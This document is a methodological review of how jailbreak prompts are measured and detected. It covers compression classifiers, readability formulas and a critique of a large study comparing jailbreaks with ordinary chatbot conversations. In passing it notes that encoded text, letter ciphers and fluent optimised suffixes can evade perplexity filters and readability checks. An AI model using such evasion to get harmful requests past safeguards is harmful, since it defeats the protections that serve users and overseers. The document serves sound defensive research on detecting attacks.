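No published study appears to have used gzip, zlib or a similar program to build a jailbreak detector. The closest evidence is Creo and colleagues' comparison, in which successful jailbreaks had only slightly lower LZW ratios than ordinary conversations. *SecurityLingua* (2025) defends against jailbreaks with "prompt compression", but there the term means deleting the least important tokens from a prompt to reveal its intention.

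Researchers have used compression to classify other material, including network attacks. *Analyzing Worms and Network Traffic using Compression* used differences in compression ratio to flag unusual network sessions without prior knowledge of the attack.

Comparing a text with known examples uses more information than a single ratio. For each class, the program measures how many bytes the new text adds to the compressed size of a collection of examples, as in priming, and chooses the class with the smallest increase. Hurwitz and colleagues tested this method and related ones on news stories and Android malware.

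| Accuracy | Best compression method | Best conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, 10 examples per class | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| News topics, all training data | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Malware, 10 examples per class | 76.6% | 54.0% |
| Malware, all training data | 93.6% | 85.2% |

These results come from the best of many configurations, so a method chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Compression had a clear advantage only for malware. Jailbreak prompts are ordinary text like news stories, but many share copied text, so it is hard to predict whether compression would have a clear advantage for them.

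A jailbreak classifier of this kind would need one collection of known jailbreaks and one of ordinary messages. It should recognise copied templates well, because a copy adds few bytes to a collection that already contains the original. It would have little evidence for classifying a newly worded attack. gzip's window is also too small, since it holds only about a dozen prompts of the average length in *Do Anything Now*. Language models would not necessarily work better. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that these models compress text well but give unpredictable results when used to classify it by compression distance, probably because two unrelated texts joined together are unlike anything in their training data.

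A fair test would keep all versions of a template on the same side of the split between training and test prompts. Otherwise the classifier could score well merely by recognising copies. The normalized compression distance can help to find these versions:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two prompts compress to 400 bytes each and to 460 bytes together, their distance is 60/400, or 0.15, which suggests a shared template. If they compress to 780 bytes together, the distance is 0.95, and they have almost no wording in common.

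## Computing readability scores

Most readability formulas use average sentence length and a measure of word difficulty to estimate the school grade a reader needs to understand a text. Researchers fitted the best-known formulas to manuals and school texts decades before large language models existed.

### The three main formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses syllables to measure word difficulty:

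grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

*Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) fitted the Flesch-Kincaid grade level for the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. The researchers gave 531 enlisted personnel a reading test and passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the readers filled in at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The researchers then chose the weights that best predicted these grades.

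Even on the 18 passages that Kincaid and colleagues used to fit the formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade differs from the measured grade by 2.1 on average, and by more than one grade for 13 passages. They describe readability formulas as accurate only to within one grade, which understates this error.

The Coleman-Liau index, also from 1975, counts letters, which are easier for a computer to count than syllables. The website Readability Formulas gives its constants:

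grade = 0.0588 × L − 0.296 × S − 15.8

In the Coleman-Liau index, L is the number of letters per 100 words, and S is the number of sentences per 100 words. Coleman and Liau wanted the US Office of Education to be able to grade all public-school textbooks by machine.

The Dale-Chall formula, first published in 1948 for school texts, checks each word against a list. The current list has 3,000 words that American fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, could reliably understand.

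score = 0.1579 × (percentage of words not on the list) + 0.0496 × (words / sentences)

If more than 5% of the words are not on the list, the program adds 3.6365 to the score. In a 60-word message with 15-word sentences, going from three unlisted words to four therefore raises the score from 1.5 to 5.4.

A Dale-Chall score has to be converted to a grade level. Scores from 5.0 to 5.9 correspond to fifth or sixth grade, and scores of 9.0 or more to college. The health jailbreaks and the ordinary messages that Hussain and colleagues compared both have average scores at college level.

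### A worked example

Suppose a user types a 60-word message with no full stops, and the words average 1.4 syllables. A program counts the message as one sentence, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 60 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59, or 24.3, well beyond a university degree. Adding full stops to divide the same words into four sentences of 15 lowers the grade to 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59, or 6.8.

The table also includes the Automated Readability Index, which uses sentence length and characters per word. The index normally counts punctuation marks as characters, but the values here are based only on letters.

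| Formula | No full stops | Four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 24.3 | 6.8 |
| Automated Readability Index | 28.8 | 6.3 |
| Coleman-Liau | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Dale-Chall, as a grade | 11–12 | 5–6 |
| Average of the four | 18.4 | 6.5 |

The last row is a "consensus" grade, calculated here by averaging several formulas, as some programs do. Others round each grade and report the most common one. Averaging cancels out errors only when the formulas make different mistakes. These formulas share most of their inputs, and the missing full stops raise all four grades. Kincaid and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between three formulas they had adjusted for the Navy, and concluded that these measured much the same thing. Taking the most common grade doesn't help with the unpunctuated message either, since no two formulas give it the same rounded grade.

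The spread between the formulas is more informative than their average. The formulas differ by about 2 grades on the punctuated message and 20 on the unpunctuated one. A spread that large usually means the software has miscounted something.

### Inputs that break the formulas

Kincaid and colleagues wrote their counting rules for people and told them to count each grammatically independent unit of thought as a sentence. For one of the formulas, they warn: "Don't rely on a period to tell you where a sentence ends." A person following these rules could have found the four sentences in the unpunctuated message and arrived at 6.8. Software usually looks for punctuation marks instead, which causes many of its failures on prompts.

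In a message without full stops, each additional word adds 0.39 to the Flesch-Kincaid grade, so a 200-word message with 1.4 syllables per word scores 78.9. Texts that average more than about 40 words per sentence are worth inspecting. Researchers can use a program to restore punctuation in both attacks and ordinary messages, or use Coleman-Liau, which changed by only 1.5 grades in the example. Web addresses, version numbers and abbreviations make the grade too low if the software treats their dots as the ends of sentences.

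Bullet lists often have no full stops. Ten items of six words each, with 1.5 syllables per word, score 25.5 if the software joins them into one sentence and about 4.5 if it counts each item separately. The second result is closer to the Navy rules, which count fragments as sentences. Software should therefore end a sentence at each new bullet, but not at every line break, because pasted emails often have them mid-sentence.

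Readability formulas predict how well people understand prose, so the grades they give code are meaningless, whether very high or normal. A name such as "getUserAccountBalance" counts as one word of seven syllables, and the dots in file names may count as full stops. Researchers should remove the code and score the remaining text.

Encoded strings can produce even stranger scores. Base64, a common way to store data as text, would turn the punctuated 60-word message into a single 428-character "word" with a Coleman-Liau grade of about 2,470. That grade is easy to notice in a list of scores but not in an average, because one such message among 1,000 would raise the average by about 2.5.

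A cipher that swaps each letter for another is harder to notice. The words and sentences keep their lengths, so the Coleman-Liau grade stays at 7.5 even though the message is unreadable until decoded. The Dale-Chall score rises to about 20 because almost none of the words are on its list of familiar words. A check against a large dictionary would identify both kinds of encoding, and researchers should leave these texts unscored.

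Optimised suffixes may not produce unusual readability scores. Suppose the punctuated message gains a suffix of 20 "words" that average 2.5 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade rises from 6.8 to 10.4, which is normal for ordinary prose. If the suffix also contains four stray exclamation marks that split it into five "sentences", the grade is only 7.6. The garbled message about soil from Melamed and colleagues scores about 10, which would normally mean that a tenth-grader could read it. Where researchers can separate the request from the suffix, they should compute readability for the request alone and use perplexity for the suffix.

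Very short messages often get impossible grades. Relari's software documentation, *Flesch Kincaid Readability*, gives a grade of −1.45 for "The cat sat on the mat." The one-word message "Photosynthesis" scores 43.8. One extra syllable changes the grade by 2.0 in a six-word message but by only 0.07 in a 170-word passage, the average length in the Navy study. A list of formulas from the University of North Carolina describes using three 100-word passages to calculate a Flesch-Kincaid grade.

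Repeating long words can inflate readability grades even in normal prose. Kincaid and colleagues expected repeated technical terms to push the grades of Navy manuals above their actual difficulty for trainees. The same can happen when a role-play prompt keeps repeating a character's name. In a 200-word prompt, using a five-syllable name ten times instead of a one-syllable name adds 2.4 grades, though the reader has to learn the name only once.

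The English weights don't apply to other languages. Spanish words have more syllables on average than English ones, so Spanish text gets a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade than English text of the same difficulty. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program may count a whole sentence as one word. Dale-Chall gives at least 19.4 to any text with no words on its list. Some languages have their own formulas, such as the Swedish LIX, which adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with more than six letters. LIX scores usually range from 20 to 60, so they can't be compared with grades.

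A reasonable rule is to leave a message unscored if it contains fewer than 100 words of English prose after code, encoded strings and suffixes are removed, or if its sentence boundaries can't be identified. As with lexical diversity, studies should report how many messages they left out of each group.

### Agreement with human judges

Even on clean prose, the formulas' scores often don't match how hard readers find the text. Kincaid and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.70 between existing formulas and schoolchildren's results on comprehension tests, so the formulas accounted for about half of the variation in those results. Recent research on adults reading about science has found much weaker agreement.

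In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) used 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries and GPT-3 wrote others. People had rated how easy each summary was to read, from 1 to 5. Cachola and colleagues compared the average ratings with scores from eight readability formulas and ratings by five language models. They reversed the sign of the scores where necessary, so a positive correlation always means agreement.

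| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Flesch-Kincaid, the formula researchers in this field used most, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ratings. Flesch Reading Ease, an older formula, did better with the same two inputs, sentence length and syllables per word. Flesch-Kincaid gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight relative to syllables as Flesch Reading Ease does, which may have made it less accurate here.

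The ranking of the formulas is uncertain because the sample is small. With 60 independent texts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall. The uncertainty is probably greater, since several summaries describe the same paper. The summaries may also vary less in difficulty than school texts, which would lower every correlation.

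Readers gave one summary about a breath test for lung disease an average of 4.05 out of 5, but six of the eight formulas put it at college level or above. The summary contains the long term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explains it. By contrast, a medical abstract full of abbreviations such as "GCDC" got a Flesch-Kincaid grade of only 10.0, because the formula treats abbreviations as short words. Across ten collections of summaries, Flesch-Kincaid ranked computer science abstracts as the second most readable, behind only summaries for children, while the best of the language models ranked them last.

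Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, tested whether the grade could improve without the text becoming easier. They took news articles simplified by five computer systems and made crude changes, such as inserting a full stop at a random place in each sentence. For one system, this lowered the average grade from 5.02 to 1.42. Also replacing the longest word in each sentence with "the" lowered it to 0.16. They collected no human ratings, so the experiment shows how easily the grade can mislead but not how often it does on normal prose. The experiment is especially relevant to prompts, where stray or missing punctuation is common.

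One recommendation is to report sentence length and syllables per word separately, so that readers can see which of them changed. In a comparison of 30 measures, these two agreed better with human judgements than a grade that combines them.

Researchers disagree about whether Flesch-Kincaid is a poor measure. *Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023) uses it because earlier work found that it correlated best with human judgements of simplicity. That claim concerns simplified versions of texts, and a formula may be better at comparing two versions of one text than at comparing texts on different subjects. Jailbreak studies usually need to compare texts on different subjects.

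In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) call Flesch-Kincaid unreliable and cite both critical papers, but they do not test how well it agrees with readers. They gave 16 people, mostly academics, a chatbot with a slider for the complexity of its answers. When participants lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter answers. Panigrahi and August therefore measured jargon, information and length separately, using the share of words not on the Dale-Chall list for jargon. Flesch scores showed similar trends to jargon and information, so the choice of measure did not change their main conclusion.

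None of these studies used jailbreak prompts. For English prose, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau have better support than Flesch-Kincaid, but a one-grade difference between attacks and ordinary messages is weak evidence with any of the three formulas. A language model may judge reading difficulty better, but it might follow the instructions in a jailbreak prompt instead of rating it, so researchers would need to check a sample of its ratings against human ones.

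### Two meanings of "readable"

Yi and colleagues use "readable" for jailbreak suffixes that look like natural language and can therefore get past a perplexity filter. Such a suffix has low perplexity but may still be hard for a person to understand. Jailbreak researchers often use the word in senses unrelated to school grades.

These two harmless texts show the difference:

| Text | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Expected perplexity |
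|---|---|---|
| "This Agreement constitutes the entire agreement between the parties with respect to the subject matter hereof and supersedes all prior agreements and understandings, whether written or oral." | 17.2 | Low |
| "Cup of the ran two. Hat is by sky we. Dog at blue no six." | −1.8 | High |

The first is a standard contract clause, which a language model can easily predict, but its long words and single long sentence give it a postgraduate reading level. The second has only short, familiar words in short sentences, so it scores as easier than any school text. But it is nonsense, and a language model would assign almost every word a low probability.

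A study that calls its jailbreaks "more readable" could mean that they are more fluent or that they are easier to understand. An attack written in legal language, for example, could be fluent without being easy to understand. Calling low-perplexity text "fluent" and text with a low grade level "easy to read" would avoid the confusion.

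## Comparing jailbreaks with ordinary conversations

Creo and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations in a very large collection of real chats, using scores from all four families. They conclude that jailbreaks are not noticeably more complex, that something in practice keeps them simple, and that attackers and defenders are not in an escalating arms race. The differences they measured are small, but how far this supports their conclusions depends on how they labelled the conversations, how long the messages were and when people wrote them.

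### The conversations and their labels

The collection has 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets.

| Dataset | Conversations | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1,000,000 | General users |
| WildChat | 990,372 | General users |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share |
| GRT2 | 72,050 | Red teaming at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 |
| OASST2 | 65,143 | General users |
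| GRT1 | 6,399 | Red teaming at DEF CON 31 |

Creo and colleagues used toxicity classifiers to find the jailbreaks among two million conversations. These programs rate text for insults, threats, sexual content and similar material. The researchers used OpenAI's ratings for LMSYS and a program called Detoxify for most of the other datasets, with a threshold of 0.5.

| User's text | Chatbot's text | Label | Conversations |
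|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | Successful jailbreak | 36,288 |
| Toxic | Not toxic | Unsuccessful jailbreak | 73,941 |
| Not toxic | Either | Ordinary | 2,114,400 |

The paper defines a jailbreak by its outcome, but these labels count a conversation as ordinary even when a polite user obtains harmful content.

Creo and colleagues then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset. Some datasets had fewer, so the final sample has 103,981 conversations instead of the planned 180,000. Jailbreaks make up at least 45% of the sample, compared with 5% of the full collection.

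They scored each user message separately with twelve metrics. Three measure length in words, tokens and bytes. The others are mean surprisal per token according to Gemma-3-1B, tokens per byte, type-token ratio, LZW compression ratio, a consensus readability grade, deviation from the usual pattern of word frequencies (Zipf's law), estimated working-memory load, and two measures of how well a message connects with later ones. The introduction also mentions human-judged sophistication, but none of the twelve metrics involves human judges.

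### Cliff's delta and the AUC

With more than 250,000 user messages, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Creo and colleagues therefore rely on an effect size, Cliff's delta, which compares every jailbreak message with every ordinary one:

δ = P(the jailbreak scores higher) − P(the ordinary message scores higher)

Suppose three jailbreaks have 30, 50 and 80 words, and three ordinary messages have 10, 50 and 60. Pairing each jailbreak with each ordinary message gives nine pairs. The jailbreak is longer in five, the ordinary message is longer in three, and one pair is tied. Delta is (5 − 3) / 9, or 0.22. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means neither group tends to score higher.

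The AUC counts a tie as half a win, so here it is 5.5 / 9, or 0.61. One measure can always be converted to the other. The probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie add up to one, so adding one to delta gives twice the probability of a win plus the probability of a tie, which is twice the AUC:

AUC = (δ + 1) / 2

Both measures use only the order of the scores, so a few extreme values have little effect on them. This helps with the readability grades, which have a standard deviation of 81.74 among unsuccessful jailbreaks. Only malformed input, such as long texts without full stops, could produce such a spread.

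### The results

| Average per user message | Ordinary | Unsuccessful jailbreak | Successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 45.8 | 60.5 | 86.4 |
| Tokens | 77.3 | 89.6 | 128.0 |
| Bytes | 328 | 391 | 552 |
| Mean surprisal per token | 5.50 | 6.10 | 5.90 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| LZW compression ratio | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Readability grade | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The groups overlap almost completely, although some of the gaps between them look large in terms of perplexity. If the surprisals use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 245, 446 and 365, but the standard deviation within each group is about 3, which is a factor of 20 in perplexity.

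Creo and colleagues calculated delta for each metric and each pair of groups, which gave 36 values. They treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Only three values fell outside that range, all from comparing successful jailbreaks with ordinary messages.

| Metric | Delta | AUC | AUC if low scores count as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.20 | 0.60 | – |
| Type-token ratio | −0.18 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
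| LZW compression ratio | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Mean of all 36 values | 0.016 | 0.51 | – |

A person shown one successful jailbreak and one ordinary message would be right about 60% of the time if they always guessed that the longer one was the jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks also had less varied vocabulary and more repetition, and these two effects are evidence against the idea that the attacks are sophisticated.

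The mean delta of 0.016 makes the groups look more alike than they are, because positive and negative values cancel out. A metric with a delta of 0.20 and another with −0.18 average 0.01, although both separate the groups to some extent. The 36 values have a standard deviation of 0.085, so their typical size, measured by the root mean square, is about 0.09, which is still small but more than five times the mean. The mean also includes 12 values that compare successful with unsuccessful jailbreaks and involve no ordinary messages.

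Cliff's delta can also miss a small group of unusual attacks. If 98% of jailbreaks were indistinguishable from ordinary messages and the other 2% scored higher than every ordinary message, delta would be only 0.02. A value near zero is therefore evidence about typical jailbreaks, but very weak evidence about the most sophisticated ones.

### How wrong labels shrink the difference

A toxicity classifier detects offensive text, not attempts to get round safety training. When used to identify jailbreaks, it labels a user who swears about a broken spreadsheet as an attacker and may miss someone who uses a polite role-play to obtain forbidden instructions.

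The effect on delta can be calculated. Let p be the share of real attacks among the conversations with a jailbreak label, and q the share of real attacks among those with an ordinary label. A random pair with one message from each labelled group falls into one of four cases:

| Message labelled jailbreak | Message labelled ordinary | Probability | Expected delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Really ordinary | p(1 − q) | δ |
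| Real attack | Real attack | pq | 0 |
| Really ordinary | Really ordinary | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0 |
| Really ordinary | Real attack | (1 − p)q | −δ |

Multiplying each probability by its delta and adding up the results gives:

observed δ = [p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] × δ = (p − q) × δ

If 40% of the labelled jailbreaks and 1% of the labelled ordinary conversations were real attacks, a true delta of 0.40 would appear as 0.39 × 0.40, or 0.16, and the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.58. With the same proportions, the reported delta of 0.20 for length would correspond to a true delta of about 0.51.

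These values of p and q are only illustrations, since Creo and colleagues did not measure them. Other research suggests that p could be low. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the dataset of that name, ran both Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool on its user messages. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of them and Moderation flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both, which is little more than a third of the messages that either one flagged. The choice of classifier therefore greatly affects which conversations count as jailbreaks, and Creo and colleagues used different classifiers for different datasets.

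Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that Moderation flagged. Some of those users were no doubt trying to get round a refusal, but others just asked for an erotic story, which takes no more skill than asking for any other story. For WildChat at least, the comparison may therefore be largely between sexual and non-sexual conversations.

The classifiers also miss attacks. *ToxicChat* (2023) tested existing toxicity detectors on real chatbot conversations and found that they did especially badly on jailbreaks. It attributes part of the detectors' overall difficulty to friendly-looking questions with toxic intent. Missed attacks have a limited effect on q because attacks are rare among ordinary conversations. If they made up even 1% of the ordinary group, there would be about 21,000 of them, a fifth of the number of conversations that Creo and colleagues labelled as jailbreaks.

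The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the score. This requires the attacks that a classifier catches to score like those it misses, and rude ordinary messages to score like polite ones, and neither is likely. A carefully worded role-play is probably longer and harder to catch than a crude request, and the true difference in length would then be larger than the formula suggests. But a long message gives the classifier more chances to find an offensive phrase, which could create a difference in length where none exists. The formula shows how much wrong labels can matter, but it cannot recover the true value from this dataset.

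### Whether length explains the other two effects

Both the type-token ratio and the LZW ratio tend to fall as texts get longer, and successful jailbreaks were longer. The paper's correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of the two effects comes from length.

| Pair of metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Length in words and type-token ratio | −0.70 |
| Length in words and LZW ratio | −0.69 |
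| Type-token ratio and LZW ratio | 0.84 |
| Mean surprisal and LZW ratio | 0.47 |
| Mean surprisal and type-token ratio | 0.37 |
| Length in words and mean surprisal | −0.27 |
| Readability grade and any other metric | −0.07 to 0.07 |

If jailbreaks differed from ordinary messages only in length, the delta for another metric would be roughly the delta for length multiplied by that metric's correlation with length. This gives 0.20 × −0.70, or −0.14, for the type-token ratio, compared with the reported −0.18, and −0.14 for the LZW ratio, compared with the reported −0.16. These estimates assume a linear relationship, and a curved one could raise or lower them.

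For compression, however, length in bytes is more relevant than length in words, and its delta was below 0.15, so it would explain at most 0.10 of the 0.16. Length therefore probably explains most of both effects, though a small difference in repetition may remain. The two ratios also have a correlation of 0.84, so they are hardly separate findings.

Ordinary messages average 7.2 bytes per word and successful jailbreaks average 6.4, so the ordinary group may contain more code or more text in languages such as Russian and Chinese. Either would affect several of the metrics even if the two groups were equally sophisticated.

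The mix of datasets could have a similar effect. Suppose every message in one dataset is longer than every message in another, but jailbreaks and ordinary messages are equally long within each dataset. If 70% of the jailbreaks and 50% of the ordinary messages came from the dataset with longer messages, the pooled delta would be 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.20. Message lengths in real datasets overlap, so the effect would be smaller. If the delta between the datasets were 0.45, the pooled delta would be 0.09. Calculating delta within each dataset before combining the results would avoid the problem.

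Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, show that length can dominate a comparison. They generated 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four models and trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by each conversation's path through a space of word or meaning features, with an AUC of 0.991. But failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because the total length of the path carried the same information. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

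### A misreading of the length correlations

The claim by Creo and colleagues that longer texts were not more redundant conflicts with their own figures. Their LZW scores, which average about 0.8 and mostly lie between 0 and 1, must be compressed size divided by original size, a ratio that falls as repetition increases. They cannot be the share of bytes saved, because LZW could not remove 80% of a message of a few hundred bytes, or original size divided by compressed size, because that would usually be above 1.

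The compression ratio's correlation of 0.84 with the type-token ratio confirms that a lower compression ratio means more repetition, since a lower type-token ratio does too. The study's code could settle details such as how many bits each LZW code takes up, but it is already clear that longer messages scored as more redundant.

The error does not change any of the reported deltas, but it does affect how they are interpreted. A reader who believes that longer texts were less redundant has no reason to suspect that length produced the low ratios of successful jailbreaks.

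Creo and colleagues also conclude from the many weak correlations that complexity has several largely independent dimensions. But some of the correlations may be weak because of noise. Readability has almost no correlation with the other metrics, but its scores include impossible grade levels, and a few of those can pull a Pearson correlation close to zero.

### Differences between groups of users

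The two DEF CON events differed more than any other pair of datasets, with a delta of −0.45 for length and 0.39 for the LZW ratio. These correspond to AUCs of about 0.73 and 0.70 in the more favourable direction. Differences between specialised communities and the general public were mostly small or negligible. Creo and colleagues take this as further evidence that all kinds of users write with similar complexity.

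Alternatively, the scores may mostly reflect the situation in which people write. Messages from the two events differed from each other far more than jailbreaks differed from ordinary messages, even though both events drew on the same community. The contestants' task or the system they used may well explain this. A difference in length alone would also produce the opposite signs seen for length and compression.

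The specialised datasets are weak evidence of what skilled attackers do. Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from both DEF CON datasets and ShareGPT and found that most were not jailbreak attempts. Many users were asking general knowledge questions or trying out the system, perhaps to prepare for an attack.

### The trend over time

Only WildChat, which runs from April 2023 to May 2024, covers a long enough period to measure a trend. The complexity of user messages hardly changed, with an average delta of −0.025. The toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023, with a delta of −0.217, and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to updates of the GPT models behind the chatbot.

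They treat this fall as evidence that safety mechanisms improved. Yet it is about as large as the 0.20 difference in length between successful jailbreaks and ordinary messages, which they do not consider a meaningful difference in complexity. They should judge both effects by the same standard.

The stability is also less certain than it appears. The trend lines seem to cover user messages in general, so other users' messages could hide a change among attackers. Small changes could also add up if each monthly value is measured against the month before. For bell-shaped scores, thirteen steps of −0.025 would add up to a delta of about −0.3, although that would be a fall in complexity and so not evidence of escalation.

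*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found a similar trend in WildChat, where the number of user messages per conversation and the length of English sentences dropped slightly. In Microsoft's Bing Copilot, however, the number of messages and their complexity both rose about 1.5 times over the study period. The study covers all users, not attackers in particular, but it shows that a trend in WildChat may not hold for other chatbots.

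*Do Anything Now* collected jailbreak prompts directly, and its results suggest the opposite. It identified 1,405 jailbreaks, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, among 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and two open datasets. The jailbreaks grew longer over that period, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. The earliest family of templates averaged 426 tokens, and a later, more elaborate one averaged 934.

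This looks like attackers responding to defenders, though three peaks in a year could be a coincidence. The sources of the prompts also changed. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, and people may post longer prompts there than on Reddit or Discord. Newer templates were not necessarily more effective.

The two studies' findings on length are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Jailbreaks had 1.5 times as many tokens as regular prompts in *Do Anything Now*, and successful jailbreaks had 1.7 times as many as ordinary messages in Creo and colleagues' sample. The jailbreaks' absolute lengths differ widely, at 555 and 128 tokens respectively, because prompts that people publish for others to reuse are much longer than most chat messages.

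### Does a missing power law show a limit?

Creo and colleagues also tested whether the scores follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common. If message lengths followed a power law, for example, each tenfold increase in length might make messages 100 times rarer, whether from 10 words to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. None of the 36 combinations of metric and conversation type passed the test, so Creo and colleagues infer that the complexity of jailbreaks is bounded.

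The absence of a power law does not show that attack complexity has an upper limit. The alternatives tested, exponential and lognormal distributions, also have no upper limit, although very high values are rarer in them. If attack complexity followed a lognormal distribution, an attack of any complexity would be possible given enough attempts.

Several metrics could not have followed a power law over a wide range because their formulas limit their values, regardless of attackers' abilities. The type-token ratio cannot exceed 1, and the measures of how well messages connect run from 0 to 1.

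The criterion for passing is also odd. Creo and colleagues count a metric as following a power law if its comparisons with both alternatives have p-values above 0.05. In the usual form of this test, a high p-value means that neither distribution fits the data significantly better than the other. A metric that fitted a power law clearly better than the alternatives would have low p-values and fail. With so much data, p-values are nearly always low, so the result was almost certain in advance.

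### The case for and against an arms race

Besides the power law, Creo and colleagues used many metrics, several populations and effect sizes instead of p-values, and found no sign that jailbreaks stood out. Over the same period, the chatbot's replies became less toxic while users' messages changed little. If attackers had an endless supply of better methods, it would probably be visible in at least some of these measurements. Creo and colleagues suggest that cognitive and linguistic limits restrict how complex users' attacks become, so developers can focus on attacks of ordinary complexity.

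Their data cover only what users attempted during the study period, and they warn that researchers or other advanced actors could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks for the public to copy. They call the present situation a "fragile equilibrium" and argue for caution in publishing new attacks.

This concession weakens the main conclusion. People copy prompts, so a single sophisticated attack can be enough to change what everyone can do, and the typical user's ability is not the most important limit. Public collections may also lack the best attacks. *Do Anything Now* describes one family of prompts that took more than 100 days to spread from Discord to other platforms, apparently because its creators had asked people not to share it publicly.

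An arms race does not require prompts to become more complex. After OpenAI's update of 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts tested in *Do Anything Now* worked less than 10% of the time. If users replace these prompts with new ones of similar length and vocabulary, attackers and defenders are still responding to each other, but none of the twelve metrics will change.

Jailbreaks in 2023 may have had low complexity only because users had little reason to write elaborate attacks when direct questions often worked. In the tests for *Do Anything Now*, GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt, and GPT-4 answered about 44%.

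Defences have since become much stronger, at least in some systems, as AISI's timed attacks showed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about these tests, Davies (2025) reported that the experts still broke every system. The time they needed also depended on the subject, with 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A dataset in which most toxic messages are sexual therefore has little bearing on the best-defended subjects. Davies expects attacks to become more complex, at least those by dedicated attackers.

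No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison on newer conversations. The data from 2023 and 2024 are still good evidence that most toxic messages to chatbots of that period did not have unusually complex wording, but we can infer little from them about attacks on the systems of 2026, which are harder to jailbreak.

### Why Burden and colleagues found the opposite

Burden and colleagues found that harmful conversations tended to be more complex. Their finding differs from that of Creo and colleagues mostly because they added up the surprisal of all the user's tokens, whereas Creo and colleagues averaged it per token.

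In Creo and colleagues' data, multiplying the average number of tokens by the average surprisal gives a rough total surprisal of about 755 for a successful jailbreak (128 × 5.90) and about 425 for an ordinary message (77.3 × 5.50). The product of two averages is not exactly the average total, but on this measure successful jailbreaks would be about 1.8 times as complex. Attacks are longer in both datasets, and only the summed measure counts length as complexity.

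The comparison groups also differ. Burden and colleagues compared only the most and least harmful fifths of a set of attacks, which makes differences easier to find than splitting all conversations at a toxicity threshold.

### A sounder comparison

A better study would label each conversation twice, once for whether the user tried to bypass the safety training and once for whether the reply gave the user what the attack was meant to obtain. A single label can confuse the two. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited the labels in ToxicChat and found that many of the disputed cases came from confusing the intent of a prompt with the harm in the response, particularly when the chatbot had refused a jailbreak attempt.

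To judge intent, *Do Anything Now* relied largely on the tags users gave their own prompts. Three people then independently labelled 400 of the prompts and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (1 is complete agreement). Chat logs have no such tags, and labellers would probably agree less often on the users' intent. To judge outcomes, the study counted an attack as successful only if the reply answered the forbidden question, which is stricter than checking the reply for toxic words.

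Researchers need to label only a sample of the two million conversations, which are too many for people to label in full. With 200 genuine attacks and 2,000 ordinary messages, the 95% margin of error for a delta near zero is about ±0.08, which is precise enough to detect a delta of 0.20. Accurate labels would improve the result more than another million conversations with doubtful labels. Finding 200 attacks is difficult when they are rare. Several detectors together would find more candidates than one, but researchers should also read a random sample of the remaining conversations to see what kinds of attack the detectors miss.

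Each jailbreak needs one or more ordinary messages for comparison. These should be in the same language, come from the same dataset and month, be within perhaps 10% of the jailbreak's length, and match its topic. *Do Anything Now* found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts about games, characters and stories, so an ordinary role-play is a fairer comparison for a role-play attack than a question about spreadsheets.

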